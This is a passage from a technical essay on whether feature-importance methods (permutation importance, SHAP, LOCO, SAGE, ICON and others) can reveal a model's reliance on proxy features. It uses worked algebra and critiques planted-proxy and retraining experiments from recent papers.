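$$2\left(\frac{2}{3k}\right)^2 \times 1.25 = \frac{1.111}{k^2}.$$

With three copies, each copy scores 0.123, still just above the 0.111 for $C$. With four, each scores 0.069 and $C$ ranks first. With twelve, each scores 0.008. The model makes the same predictions in every case, and it fails just as badly if the proxy stops predicting the outcome. Shuffling all the copies with the same permutation still raises the loss by 1.111.

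Mean absolute SHAP falls more slowly, as $0.595/k$, but $C$ still ranks above each copy once there are four copies. LOCO and conditional permutation importance drop to zero for the copies once there are two, because each copy makes the other redundant. An auditor who used either of these two scores would see only $C$ on the list.

Shuffling columns in groups solves this if the auditor can find the right groups. Grouping by correlation can put core features in the same group as proxies, because they correlate with each other too. In this example the correlation between $C$ and $P$ is 0.63, and a group containing both would score high whichever of the two the model used.

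We also assumed that the copies share the weight equally. With two copies, weights of 5/3 and −1 also add up to 2/3 and give the same predictions on every real row, but the copies' permutation scores become 6.94 and 2.5. Retraining can move the weights between such solutions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

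### Scores computed after the shift

If an auditor obtains labelled data from the new hospital and recomputes the scores, permutation importance is misleading. $P$ is already independent of $Y$ and $C$ there, so shuffling it does not change the expected error, and its score is zero. The score for $C$ is 0.333. An auditor who read only these scores would conclude that the model uses $C$ and ignores $P$, even though $P$ was adding 0.556 to the error.

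Mean absolute SHAP for $P$ is still 0.595, because the calculation uses only the model and the spread of the features. This makes it the better guide to reliance here, but also means it can't be used to distinguish a helpful proxy from a harmful one.

With a reversed proxy, permutation importance on the new data is −1.111, which means shuffling $P$ improves the predictions. A clearly negative score on deployment data is therefore a warning, as is a score near zero for a feature that scored high in training. Both checks need deployment labels, which an auditor could use to measure the loss directly.

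No importance score can show before deployment whether a relation will last. Suppose we replace the number of tests, $P$, with a second blood measurement, $R$, that has the same joint distribution with $Y$ and $C$ in the training data. Least squares gives $R$ the weight 2/3, and every score in the table is the same for $R$ as for $P$. Suppose also that $R$ works at every hospital and $P$ at only one. A rule that flags features by their scores must flag both or neither, so it either misses $P$ or flags a legitimate feature. The same argument applies to any quantity calculated from the model and the training distribution.

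### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Suppose the hospital follows the advice to drop $P$ and uses the refitted model, $C/2$. The table still has the column of test counts, and an auditor computes SHAP values for both columns. Conditional SHAP, the version that samples missing features given the known ones, still assigns importance to $P$.

If only $P$ is known, the expected value of $C$ is $0.8P$, so the expected prediction is $0.4P$. If $C$ is already known, adding $P$ doesn't change the expected prediction. The share of $P$ is the average of these two contributions, $0.4P$ and 0, which is $0.2P$. Its mean size is 0.178, compared with 0.472 for $C$. An auditor who used this score to look for any use of test counts would raise a false alarm, whereas the independent version gives $P$ a share of zero.

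SAGE, which divides the reduction in loss among the features, does worse when it draws missing features conditionally. The expected prediction given $P$, which is $0.4P$, has a squared error of 0.4, lower than the model's 0.5, because $P$ is less noisy than $C$. SAGE therefore assigns 0.3 to the unused proxy and 0.2 to the core feature, so the only feature the model uses ranks second.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, give the general formula. If a model uses only a feature $B$, so that $f(B,R) = g(B)$, then conditional SHAP gives the unused feature $R$

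$$\phi_R = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\Big).$$

Substituting $C$ for $B$ and $P$ for $R$ gives a credit of $0.2P$. They also prove that the sign of this credit can change when the data change but the model does not. In the worked example, the credit is $+0.2P$ at the training hospital, zero where $P$ is independent of $C$, and $-0.2P$ where the association between $P$ and $C$ is reversed.

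Another of their lemmas covers exact redundancy. If $m$ features each determine the same hidden quantity and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each feature, including the one in use, $1/m$ of the credit. In executable files, packing (compressing or encrypting a program) might be such a quantity, since it affects the byte counts, entropy and readable strings.

Mohseni and colleagues tested this on EMBER-2018, a public malware detection dataset, by adding exact duplicates of features. When each of 20 features has one duplicate, the lemma predicts that the originals lose half their SHAP total. For a LightGBM detector, which is made of decision trees, their total fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%.

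This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper describes the detector as fixed, but it explains the results by how the trees choose splits among duplicates, which suggests that the trees were trained with the duplicates present. In that case, the model was using some of the copies, and the result resembles the sharing of weight in the previous section. With up to 100 duplicates, the loss stayed around 40–50%, whereas under $1/m$ it would approach 100%. Results for an XGBoost detector were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% of their credit and others briefly gaining. The algebra for the ideal score is sound, but it does not reliably predict the scores that a tree model and its SHAP software will produce when there are many duplicates.

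### Rows that could never occur

Conditional scores have these drawbacks, but they are meant to avoid the impossible rows that ordinary shuffling creates. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy in a table that also records sex makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so these predictions depend on how that kind of model extrapolates. The independent version of SHAP has the same problem because it also combines values from different rows.

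To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated a label that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the largest weights were 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all gave the right order. When they correlated the first two features at 0.9, forests and networks ranked that pair above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still gave the right order.

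A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The label depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ correlates with $x_1$ at 0.9:

1. The training points lie close to the diagonal, where both features are low or both are high.
2. Some trees split on $x_2$, since near the diagonal it works almost as well as $x_1$.
3. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many points into the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low.
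4. In an empty corner some trees return an average from the low end of the data and others from the high end. The prediction changes a lot, and $x_2$ looks important.

Hooker and Mentch conclude that such scores mislead and recommend refitting the model or restricting the shuffle. This is right for learning how the label depends on the features, but less clearly right for an audit. In step 4 the forest responds to $x_2$ in the empty corners, so it relies on $x_2$ by the definition used here. The harm depends on whether deployment data fall in those corners. Some combinations, such as a pregnant man, will never occur in a hospital's data. But a hospital that orders tests at random will send very ill patients with few tests, a combination that hardly exists in the training data. The deployed model will then extrapolate as it did in the audit, and permutation importance will have predicted the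 damage correctly.

### Detecting and restricting the extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test for when a permutation score depends on extrapolation. It uses the fact that a tree's prediction for a row is an average over the training rows in the same leaf, the final group into which the tree sorts that row. If those training rows are far from the row in question, the forest is extrapolating. The test has four steps:

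1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
2. Shuffle each feature in turn and measure the average distance from every row to the training rows in its leaves.
3. Do the same for the random column, which is independent of everything and so gives a baseline.
4. Compare the distances for each feature with the baseline, and calculate how likely a difference of that size would be by chance.

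In a simulation with two correlated features and six independent ones, the correlated features had inflated permutation scores and p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also worked for the sine and cosine of a random angle, which have no linear correlation but depend on each other completely.

Another simulation had two blocks of three correlated features and two independent features. Permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while conditional permutation importance ranked them first. On a dataset of 178 wines, the features with the largest gap between the two scores tended to have lower p-values.

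The test breaks down with many columns, because distances between points become similar in high dimensions. In simulated data with 50 to 150 rows, p-values for correlated features rose as the number of features grew towards 250. In such cases, Foote and Krizanc recommend combining columns before running the test. The test also does not determine what a better score would be. When evaluating the test, they treat the conditional score as the true importance, but an auditor worried about $P$ becoming independent has reason not to.

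Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, change how the feature is shuffled. An existing method predicts the feature from the other features and shuffles only the prediction errors. In the worked example, the prediction for $P$ is $C/2$. The method shuffles the errors $P - C/2$ across patients and adds them back to the predictions, so a patient with a high blood measurement still tends to get a high test count. But if the features aren't normally distributed, this can produce values outside their possible range.

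Borgonovo and colleagues therefore replace each value by its rank, convert the ranks to a normal distribution, shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the original data if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features. In a demonstration with two features correlated at 0.95, an ordinary shuffle scattered points far from the data, the older method left some outside the possible range, and the new method kept them within the original cloud of points.

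A second proposal applies the same conversion to knockoffs, synthetic columns that imitate the dependence among the real columns. A third divides a feature's range into intervals and moves each row only between the ends of its own interval, which keeps the changes small. The researchers tested their methods on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, among others, and report a "dramatic improvement" over unrestricted scores in identifying the features that generate the label.

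Identifying those features differs from finding a proxy that could break. A restricted shuffle leaves in place the part of $P$ that $C$ can predict, so the conditional score omits the model's use of that part, which is $1.111 - 0.667 = 0.444$. The better the other columns predict a proxy, the lower its conditional score.

Du and colleagues argue that the choice of importance score depends on the purpose. Conditional permutation importance and LOCO treat information that several features share as redundant. This is suitable for deciding which measurements to buy, but not for identifying which columns carry the predictive signal. Their alternative converts the features into independent ones, scores those, and passes each score back to the original columns in proportion to how strongly each column depends on that independent feature.

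For normal variables and a linear relation, the score reduces to a classical way of dividing up the explained variance. In the worked example it assigns $P$ 0.567 and $C$ 0.267, which add up to the 0.833 that the two explain together. The score describes the best possible predictor for the data, not a particular fitted model. $P$ would still get 0.567 if the hospital were using $C/2$, so the score can't show whether a model relies on a proxy.

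### A limit on inferences from SHAP values

The independent version of SHAP has looked fairly reliable so far, but only with a linear model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that with flexible models, a feature's SHAP value for one case may give no information about how the model responds to that feature near that case.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, and the independent version of SHAP have both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense, since it gives $P$ a share in the model $C/2$.

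Suppose a model $f$ has one feature, $x$, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. By completeness, the SHAP value of $x$ at $x = 0$ is $f(0)$ minus the average of $f$.

- If $f(x) = 0$ everywhere, the SHAP value is 0, and the model ignores the feature.
- If $f(x) = x$, the SHAP value is again 0, but the model responds to every change in the feature.
- If $f$ is 0 near $x = 0$ and rises further out so that its average is 0.5, the SHAP value is −0.5, although small changes to the feature have no effect.

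The proof generalises this. One fixes any behaviour near the case, then adjusts the model far away until the share takes whatever value one likes. Two models that behave differently near the case can therefore have the same SHAP value for the feature. Now let an auditor use any rule to decide between the two behaviours from the SHAP values. The specificity of the rule is its worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is present, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

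$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than an auditor could do by tossing a coin. A corollary applies it to spurious features, for instance to whether the output for an X-ray changes with the pixels of a watermark.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour nearby with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this but linear models can't, which is why SHAP correctly identified the weights in the worked example.

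The result is also a worst case over all models in the class, including ones that training might never produce. To check ordinary models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. For 20 test cases, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output changed by an unusually large amount. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted this about as well as guessing. Some methods that use only the model's behavior near the test case, such as the gradient, could do better on simple tabular data, but none did on images. Results were similar for variations between 1% and 50% of the range.

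None of this directly applies to a global audit. Mean absolute SHAP averages over many cases, and for $f(x) = x$ it is 0.5 even though the SHAP value at $x = 0$ is zero. The theorem also doesn't cover permutation importance, because permutation importance isn't complete. But the theorem is a reason not to conclude from a few patients' SHAP values that the model ignores the test count. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model, many times if necessary, which measures reliance directly.

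### What a score of zero means

Many of the disagreements above arise from differences between senses of irrelevance. Raskutti and colleagues define five and call each one a null. The table applies them to $P$ in the original model, in a version with two copies of $P$ that share the weight, and in the model $C/2$. "Yes" means that $P$ is irrelevant in that sense.

| Null | The feature is irrelevant if | Original model | Two copies | Model $C/2$ |
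| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | the model's output never depends on it | no | no | yes |
| Marginal | it is independent of the label | no | no | no |
| Conditional | it adds no information about the label to the other features | no | yes | no |
| Risk | the best achievable loss without it is no higher | no | yes | no |
| Causal | setting its value from outside would not change the label | yes | yes | yes |

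Reliance corresponds to the first row. The second, third and fifth rows do not involve the fitted model, and the risk null concerns only the best model of a given type.

Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which some of the senses coincide. The functional and conditional nulls agree if the label is an exact function of the features, the model is that function, and no feature is redundant. A copied feature violates the last condition. The risk and conditional nulls agree if the class of models is rich enough and the loss rewards predicting the whole distribution of the label. They give an example where the class is not rich enough, in which $Y = X_1^2$ and the table also has a column $X_2 = X_1^2$. Here $X_2$ adds no information to $X_1$, but a linear model needs it to predict $Y$.

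They then sort methods by the null that each one targets, and ask whether a zero score establishes it:

- **LOCO** targets the risk null. With unlimited data, and the best model of its class fitted both times, a zero score means that the null holds.
- **Knockoffs** target the conditional null. The method compares each real column with a synthetic stand-in and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it selects.
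- **Correlation** targets the marginal null, but a zero establishes it only for linear relations. If $X$ is a standard normal variable and $Y = X^2$, the correlation is zero although $X$ determines $Y$.
- **SAGE and other Shapley scores based on loss** target the risk null without identifying it. In a chain where $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences $Y$, the first feature is useless once the third is known. It still earns credit from the combinations that leave out the later two.
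- **Integrated gradients** target the functional null. An ignored feature always scores zero, but a zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

Raskutti and colleagues group permutation importance with methods that measure a model's sensitivity to its inputs, which puts it under the functional null. Borgonovo and colleagues show that, under squared error and with a perfect predictor, an unrestricted score is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. With an imperfect predictor, a feature the model uses can also score zero. In the worked example, the model was far from perfect on the deployment data, and $P$ scored zero there despite having a weight of 2/3.

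The causal null doesn't separate proxies from core features in this example. Ordering more tests doesn't make a patient sicker, so $P$ is causally irrelevant to the label. But changing the blood measurement $C$ doesn't make the patient sicker either, because the illness causes the measurement. An auditor who rejected every feature that doesn't cause the label would reject both $C$ and $P$, leaving no features to predict with.

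## Planted-proxy experiments with named features

The worked example used algebra to determine how much the model relied on the proxy. Nobody can do this by hand for a large network, so researchers plant a proxy and count how often an audit finds it. To count false alarms, they must also use the same data to audit a model that never learned the proxy, but many planted-proxy experiments omit this step.

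### An extra feature in graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. Cora, a standard dataset for this task, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 1,433 features that record which words each paper contains. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) added one yes-or-no feature to Cora and five other datasets. They switched the feature on for 95% of the nodes in a chosen target class and 5% of all other nodes, then trained new models. If Cora's seven classes were equally large, 76% of the papers with the feature would belong to the target class.

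Their audit ranks the features separately for each class:

1. Pick ten nodes of the class that differ as much as possible in the network's internal representation.
2. For each node, compute every feature's integrated gradient (formula below).
3. Average the absolute values over the ten nodes and rank the features.
4. Count a detection if the planted feature is in the top 20 for the target class.

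The integrated gradient of feature $i$ adds up its effect on the output $f_c$ for class $c$ while all the node's features grow from zero to their actual values $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Sahoo and Mishra tested 11 combinations of dataset and network type and detected the planted feature in all of them. It ranked first in nine, second in one and third in one. Even in the dataset with the fewest features, a random column would land in the top 20 only 4% of the time, so luck can't explain this. On Cora they also weakened the feature step by step, and it stayed in the top 20 even when it was on for 60% of the target class and 40% of the other papers. This is more impressive than the main result, but it comes from one type of network and one random seed.

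The main result mostly shows that a strong, isolated proxy is easy to find. Few words, if any, separate a class of papers as well as a feature with rates of 95% and 5%, and no other column carries the same information. In the worked example, by contrast, the proxy dropped below the core feature once four columns shared its weight. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting how often each feature occurs in each class would also have detected the planted one, but reply that gradients also show that the network uses it. They are right about this, because an ignored feature always scores zero. But they report no audit of a network trained without the correlation, so it is unclear how high a harmless column would have ranked. They also report no shift test, which would have measured how much accuracy depended on the feature.

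A feature's place in the top 20 is also weak evidence of how much a model relies on it. For one type of network on Squirrel, a dataset of linked Wikipedia pages, masking the top 20 features in ordinary models reduced accuracy by only 0.007. On Cora, masking the top 20 reduced accuracy by 0.194, but masking the 20 most frequent words of each class reduced it by nearly as much, 0.189. Each top-20 list that contained the planted feature also contained 19 others, which nobody classified as legitimate or not.

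The formula multiplies by $x_i$, so a feature gets no credit from nodes where it is off. The ranking for a class would therefore miss a proxy whose absence marks that class. For example, if only healthy patients' films have a token, the ranking for the disease class would miss the token, though it could still appear in the rankings for other classes.

### Audit data in which the proxy reverses

Auditors often have a model but not its training data. They then have to collect their own, in which the proxy may have a different relation to the label. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested an audit in this situation. Large multimodal models take images and text as input and produce text. The audit treats thousands of English words as possible visual concepts and scores each one:

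1. A separate image-and-text model, OpenCLIP, rates how well each word fits each image.
2. A linear regression predicts these ratings from the audited model's internal activations. The regression weights define a direction for each word.
3. The word's score is the average rate at which the log-probability of an answer, such as "malignant", rises along that direction.
4. The researchers repeat this on resampled images and keep the words whose scores differ significantly from zero, after correcting for the number of words.

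For the planted test, OpenFlamingo-4B was trained to label simple pictures, drawn for the test, as "positive" or "negative". Each picture could have a reliable feature, such as a square, and a proxy, such as a circle. The table gives the share of pictures with each feature.

| | Reliable feature: positive / negative pictures | Proxy: positive / negative pictures | Proxy's correlation with the label |
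| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 training pictures | 100% / 0% | 10% / 90% | −0.8 |
| 200 audit pictures | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% | about +0.6 |

A model that learned the proxy should treat it as evidence for "negative", so the proxy's score should be negative. Across 60 trained models, covering six pairs of features, the score had the expected sign 92% of the time. A baseline that only correlates OpenCLIP's ratings with the model's outputs had the expected sign 18% of the time. For the reliable feature, the score had the expected sign 98% of the time and the baseline 100%.

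The baseline fails because the model's outputs follow the reliable feature, and the proxy usually appears alongside that feature in the audit pictures. The outputs therefore correlate positively with the proxy, even if the model ignores it or counts it as evidence for "negative". This supports using audits that measure a model's response to a feature. The test was also harder than adding one dominant column, because the proxy was weaker than the reliable feature.

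The 92% figure may be too high, however, because Janizek and colleagues counted every negative score for the proxy as correct. The reliable feature alone predicts every training label, so some models may have learned to ignore the proxy. For those models, a negative score would be a false alarm counted as a hit. They did not audit a clean model on the reversed pictures, which would have shown how often this happens.

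Getting the sign right is also easier than finding the proxy. In this experiment the researchers already knew which of the 10,000 words to check. An earlier experiment, without the reversal, shows how much that knowledge helps. For drawings of hollow and filled ellipses, the words they expected to matter had no significant scores, but "loops" and "spots" did. For striped and solid rectangles, the significant words were "bars" and "cube". Someone who knew what was in the drawings could make sense of these words, but an auditor looking for an unknown proxy might dismiss "cube" as noise.

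In the same experiment, the researchers also measured reliance directly by comparing the model's average probability of "positive" with and without each feature on a balanced set of pictures. Across 800 measurements, the scores correlated with these effects at 0.53. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight feature pairs, but the method failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom). Geirhos and colleagues' network learned position as a proxy in the example with stars and moons, so this method might well have missed it. Without the reversal, the simple baseline did slightly better than concept ranking.

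Janizek and colleagues then applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, where the proxy was not planted. Two of the words that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that best fitted these words showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The scores suggested that one model used the ink for patients with darker skin whether or not its prompt included example cases, but for patients with lighter skin only when the prompt had none. The researchers checked this by drawing four purple dots on generated images of healthy skin, and the effects on the model's output matched the prediction. This supports the audit better than a high rank would, because changing the feature tests reliance directly.

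### Decoding a concept does not show reliance

A common way to audit a network for a concept is to train a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations in one layer. If the probe does well, the auditor concludes that the network has learned the concept. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a network recognises a brain disease from real signs of it, and the patients in the audit data are older than the healthy people. A probe can then predict age from the network's activations because they contain information about the disease.

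Their alternative divides the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the label and an unexplained share. It first combines the concepts and the label into independent components that best account for the activations. It then assigns each component's variance to the original variables. Any shared variance goes to the strongest contributor, so a concept that merely correlates with a stronger one gets little or none.

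Rane and colleagues first tested this on simulated images where they knew the role of 100 candidate concepts. Fifteen influenced the network's activations. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, though some of the 85 correlated with the influential concepts. They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven baselines: four classical statistics, linear probes and two kinds of concept vector. Their error measure runs from 0, when a method gives every concept its true share of the importance, to 1, when it gives all the importance to the wrong concepts.

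| Layer | ICON | Best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal $R^2$) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial $R^2$) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial $R^2$) |

Here marginal $R^2$ is the share of variance that a concept explains alone, and partial $R^2$ is what it explains after accounting for the other concepts. When the correlation between irrelevant and influential concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew at least eightfold, while the importance ICON assigned to them grew by at most a fifth.

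The last row matters most for an audit of reliance, because the true importance in the other rows is a concept's share of the variance inside the network, and a network can carry information that never affects its output. At the output, an ordinary regression did as well as ICON. In the layer before the output, the regression needed more data. Its partial $R^2$ took about 5,000 examples to match ICON's error, which levelled off at about 250 examples. Many medical datasets with annotated concepts are that small.

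Their second experiment is the most complete planted-proxy test of a trained network in this group. They trained ten networks on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion images, and for each network they drew the circular edge of a microscope lens on a different share of the melanomas, from 0% to 90%. They then audited all ten on test images with the lens on 10% of the melanomas. The audit's 18 variables were nine artefacts, such as rulers and plasters, and the nine diagnoses. There was no cut-off for flagging. The lens's share of the importance at the output rose from about 0% in the clean network to 43% in the network trained with the highest rate. The researchers also measured how much of each network's accuracy came from the lens, and this rose with the training rate too. That measurement is a separate check on reliance, which the graph experiment lacked.

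They then tested for false alarms with the clean network, whose training images never included the lens. They audited it on nine datasets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% every time. The linear probe gave it more as the correlation rose, up to 12%, and both kinds of concept vector gave it a substantial share throughout. A similar test used a timestamp that was in none of the training sets. For this test, the researchers audited the network that had learned the lens, adding timestamps to a growing share of the audit images that showed the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, whereas one kind of concept vector gave it about 9%, and the other varied from 0.5% to 11% across datasets.

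The clean network also shows why the choice of layer matters. ICON found the lens in its early layers, because those layers still represent most of what is in the picture, including the lens. From the fourth layer before the output onwards, ICON no longer found it. An auditor who examined only an early layer would have struggled to distinguish the clean network from the one that used the lens.

These results are also relevant to visual concept ranking, which scores words with the same kind of concept vector. If such vectors can assign importance to a feature that a clean network never learned, the reversed-proxy experiment needed a clean model to rule out that possibility. The methods differ in their details, so visual concept ranking may not produce the same false alarms.

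ICON's rule for shared variance could cause it to miss a proxy. The label is one of the variables that can be credited with variance, and in the main tests of networks that used the lens, the lens was on only 10% of the melanomas in the audit data. If an auditor used data like the training data, with the lens on 90% of melanomas, lens and label would nearly coincide, and the rule might credit the label with variance that came from the lens. Collecting audit data in which the proxy and the label are not closely correlated would avoid this, but the auditor would already have to suspect the proxy.

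### Features that the prediction function ignores

Raskutti and colleagues tested for false alarms without training a model to audit. For most scores they used the true prediction function, so they knew exactly which features it used. Each simulation had six structured features and twelve columns of random numbers, with 50, 500 or 5,000 examples. In one of them, three real inputs each had a noisy copy:

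$$x_{2k-1} = z_k, \qquad x_{2k} = z_k + \tau\varepsilon_k, \qquad f(x) = 3\,(x_1 + x_3 + x_5).$$

The copies $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$ correlate strongly with the label, but the function ignores them. Researchers often call such features proxies, but I call them stand-ins because they are not proxies in the sense used here: even in training, they add no information about the label once the real inputs are known. Assigning importance to a stand-in is a false positive. This design can't test whether a method misses a proxy that the model relies on.

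Ranking features by their correlation with the label gave the stand-ins credit. Knockoffs gave them scores near zero and separated them from the real inputs more clearly as the number of examples grew. Lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, also left them out. Permutation importance gives them exactly zero in this design, because shuffling a column the function doesn't use can't change a prediction. This supports the formula, but it doesn't show whether a trained model would have learned to ignore the stand-ins.

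MinSHAP replaces the average in the Shapley calculation with the minimum, so a feature scores only if it helps in every combination with the others. It avoided false alarms by giving the stand-ins zero, but it also gave zero to the real inputs, because each adds very little when its copy is present.

A related simulation does test for misses. Its function relies on both members of each near-identical pair of features. LOCO gave all of these features little importance, on the same scale as the random columns, while permutation importance and integrated gradients ranked them high. The results confirm the algebraic prediction for copied proxies on finite samples, although with only two copies the shared weight was still large enough for permutation importance to detect.

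SAGE did worse than every other method on simulated chains of three features. As expected from theory, it credited the earlier features even though only the last one enters the function. If the first feature were a hospital's identity, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model used that identity when it used only a measurement that the hospital affects.

Another simulation used a noisy version of the earlier example in which the table has an extra column containing the square of a feature. Lasso assigned importance to the extra column. This is a false alarm for the true function, which ignores that column, but it would be a hit for a linear model, which needs it.

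### TreeSHAP and the trigger index

TreeSHAP is a fast way to compute SHAP values for models made of decision trees. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, used trained models to compare it with a new score. The label was $Y = 3X_1 + 3X_2$ plus noise. The proxy, $X_3 = 0.7X_1$ plus noise, had no effect on the label, and $X_4$ was a column of random numbers.

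The new score, the trigger index, measures how much prediction error depends on whether a feature is available. One trains the model on many random subsets of the features, then adds or removes feature $i$ from each subset and trains again. If $q_l$ is the error with subset $l$, $q_l^{(i)}$ the error after the switch, and $L$ the number of subsets, then

$$T_i = \frac{\frac{1}{4L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(q_l^{(i)} - q_l\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}.$$

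The table shows averages over 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 examples each, for the case where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.

| Feature | TreeSHAP, random forest | TreeSHAP, XGBoost | Trigger, random forest | Trigger, XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ (real) | 2.161 | 2.333 | 0.667 | 0.585 |
| $X_2$ (real) | 2.313 | 2.345 | 0.906 | 0.811 |
| $X_3$ (stand-in) | 0.310 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
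| $X_4$ (random) | 0.069 | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

The forest's TreeSHAP score for the stand-in is more than four times the score for the random column, and Vannucci contrasts this with the stand-in's small trigger index. But the score is probably not a false alarm, because TreeSHAP credits only features on which the trees split, so the forest does use $X_3$. A likely reason is that the forest considers a random selection of features at each split, so a tree sometimes has to choose between $X_3$ and noise. XGBoost, which can choose among all four features at every split, hardly used it. Vannucci did not run a shift test that broke the link between $X_3$ and $X_1$, which would have shown how much the forest's accuracy depended on the stand-in. In either case, $X_3$ ranked third of four, so an auditor who flagged only the top two features would have missed it.

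A second scenario produced a much stronger stand-in. Here $X_1$ influences three other features, and only those three enter the label:

$$X_j = 0.7X_1 + \varepsilon_j \ \text{ for } j = 2, 3, 4, \qquad Y = 3X_2 + 3X_3 + 3X_4 + \varepsilon_Y.$$

These equations give $X_1$ a correlation of 0.77 with the label and each real input a correlation of 0.74, so a ranking by correlation would put the stand-in first. TreeSHAP ranked it last for both kinds of model, but by a smaller margin in the forest (1.60 against about 2.66 for each real input) than in XGBoost (1.07 against about 2.79). Its trigger index was also noticeable in the forest, at 0.27 against about 1.04 for each real input, because $X_1$ can partly replace any real input that a subset leaves out. When Vannucci changed the label to depend on the square of $X_2$, the trigger index for $X_1$ in the forest fell to 0.05 and its TreeSHAP score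 fell to 0.55.

Like LOCO, the index describes the learning procedure rather than one fitted model, so its lower trigger scores do not make it a better audit of a deployed model. If the deployed forest happened to split heavily on $X_1$, TreeSHAP could reveal it, but the trigger index would stay the same because it is calculated from other forests.

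## Retraining studies: how much importance rankings vary

Training a model twice on the same data with different random seeds can produce two different rankings of feature importance. Both rankings can be correct, because the two models may rely on different features. This matters most to an auditor who reads only the top of the list, since a proxy may rank third after one training run and ninth after the next.

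### The Rashomon effect

Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Correlated features are a common cause. Suppose the label is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise of variance 1, and the two features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The best linear model gives each a weight of 1. A model that moves an amount $d$ of weight from one feature to the other has an expected squared error of

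$$1 + 2(1-\rho)\,d^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a model with weights of 1.3 and 0.7 has an error of 1.018, only 1.8% above the minimum, and so does a model with weights of 0.7 and 1.3. The features' permutation importances are 3.30 and 1.02 in the first model, and 1.02 and 3.30 in the second. On a small dataset, either model could look better by chance. If the features were uncorrelated, the same weights would put the error 0.18 above the minimum, and training would be less likely to produce them.

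If $X_2$ is a proxy, held-out accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer the model that relies on it less.

### How boosting could favour one of two similar features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads propose that gradient boosting turns a small accident early in training into a large difference in importance. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), they describe the process for two correlated features, A and B:

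1. The first tree has to split on something. A and B predict the label about equally well, so a tiny difference decides the choice. Say the tree splits on A.
2. The program adds a fraction of this tree's prediction to the model and computes the residuals, the part of the label still unexplained.
3. The second tree fits the residuals. Both features are now less useful, because they share most of their signal, but A supposedly keeps a slight advantage from having been fitted already.
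4. The second tree therefore tends to split on A again, and so do later trees. A ends up with most of the splits and most of the SHAP credit.
5. With another seed, B may go first and take the credit instead.

The third step is doubtful. To support it, Caraker and colleagues replace the trees with linear fits to one feature at a time, with learning rate $\eta$, and let the label depend on A alone. After a first step on A, the gain from using A again is $(1-\eta)^2$ and the gain from B is $\rho^2(1-\eta)^2$. The gain from A is larger by a factor of $1/\rho^2$, or 1.23 at a correlation of 0.9. But the factor was the same before the first step, because A was already the better predictor, so the calculation doesn't show that a feature benefits from being used first.

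A fairer test gives both features the same role, with a label of $(A+B)/2$ plus noise. After a first step on A, the covariances with the residual are

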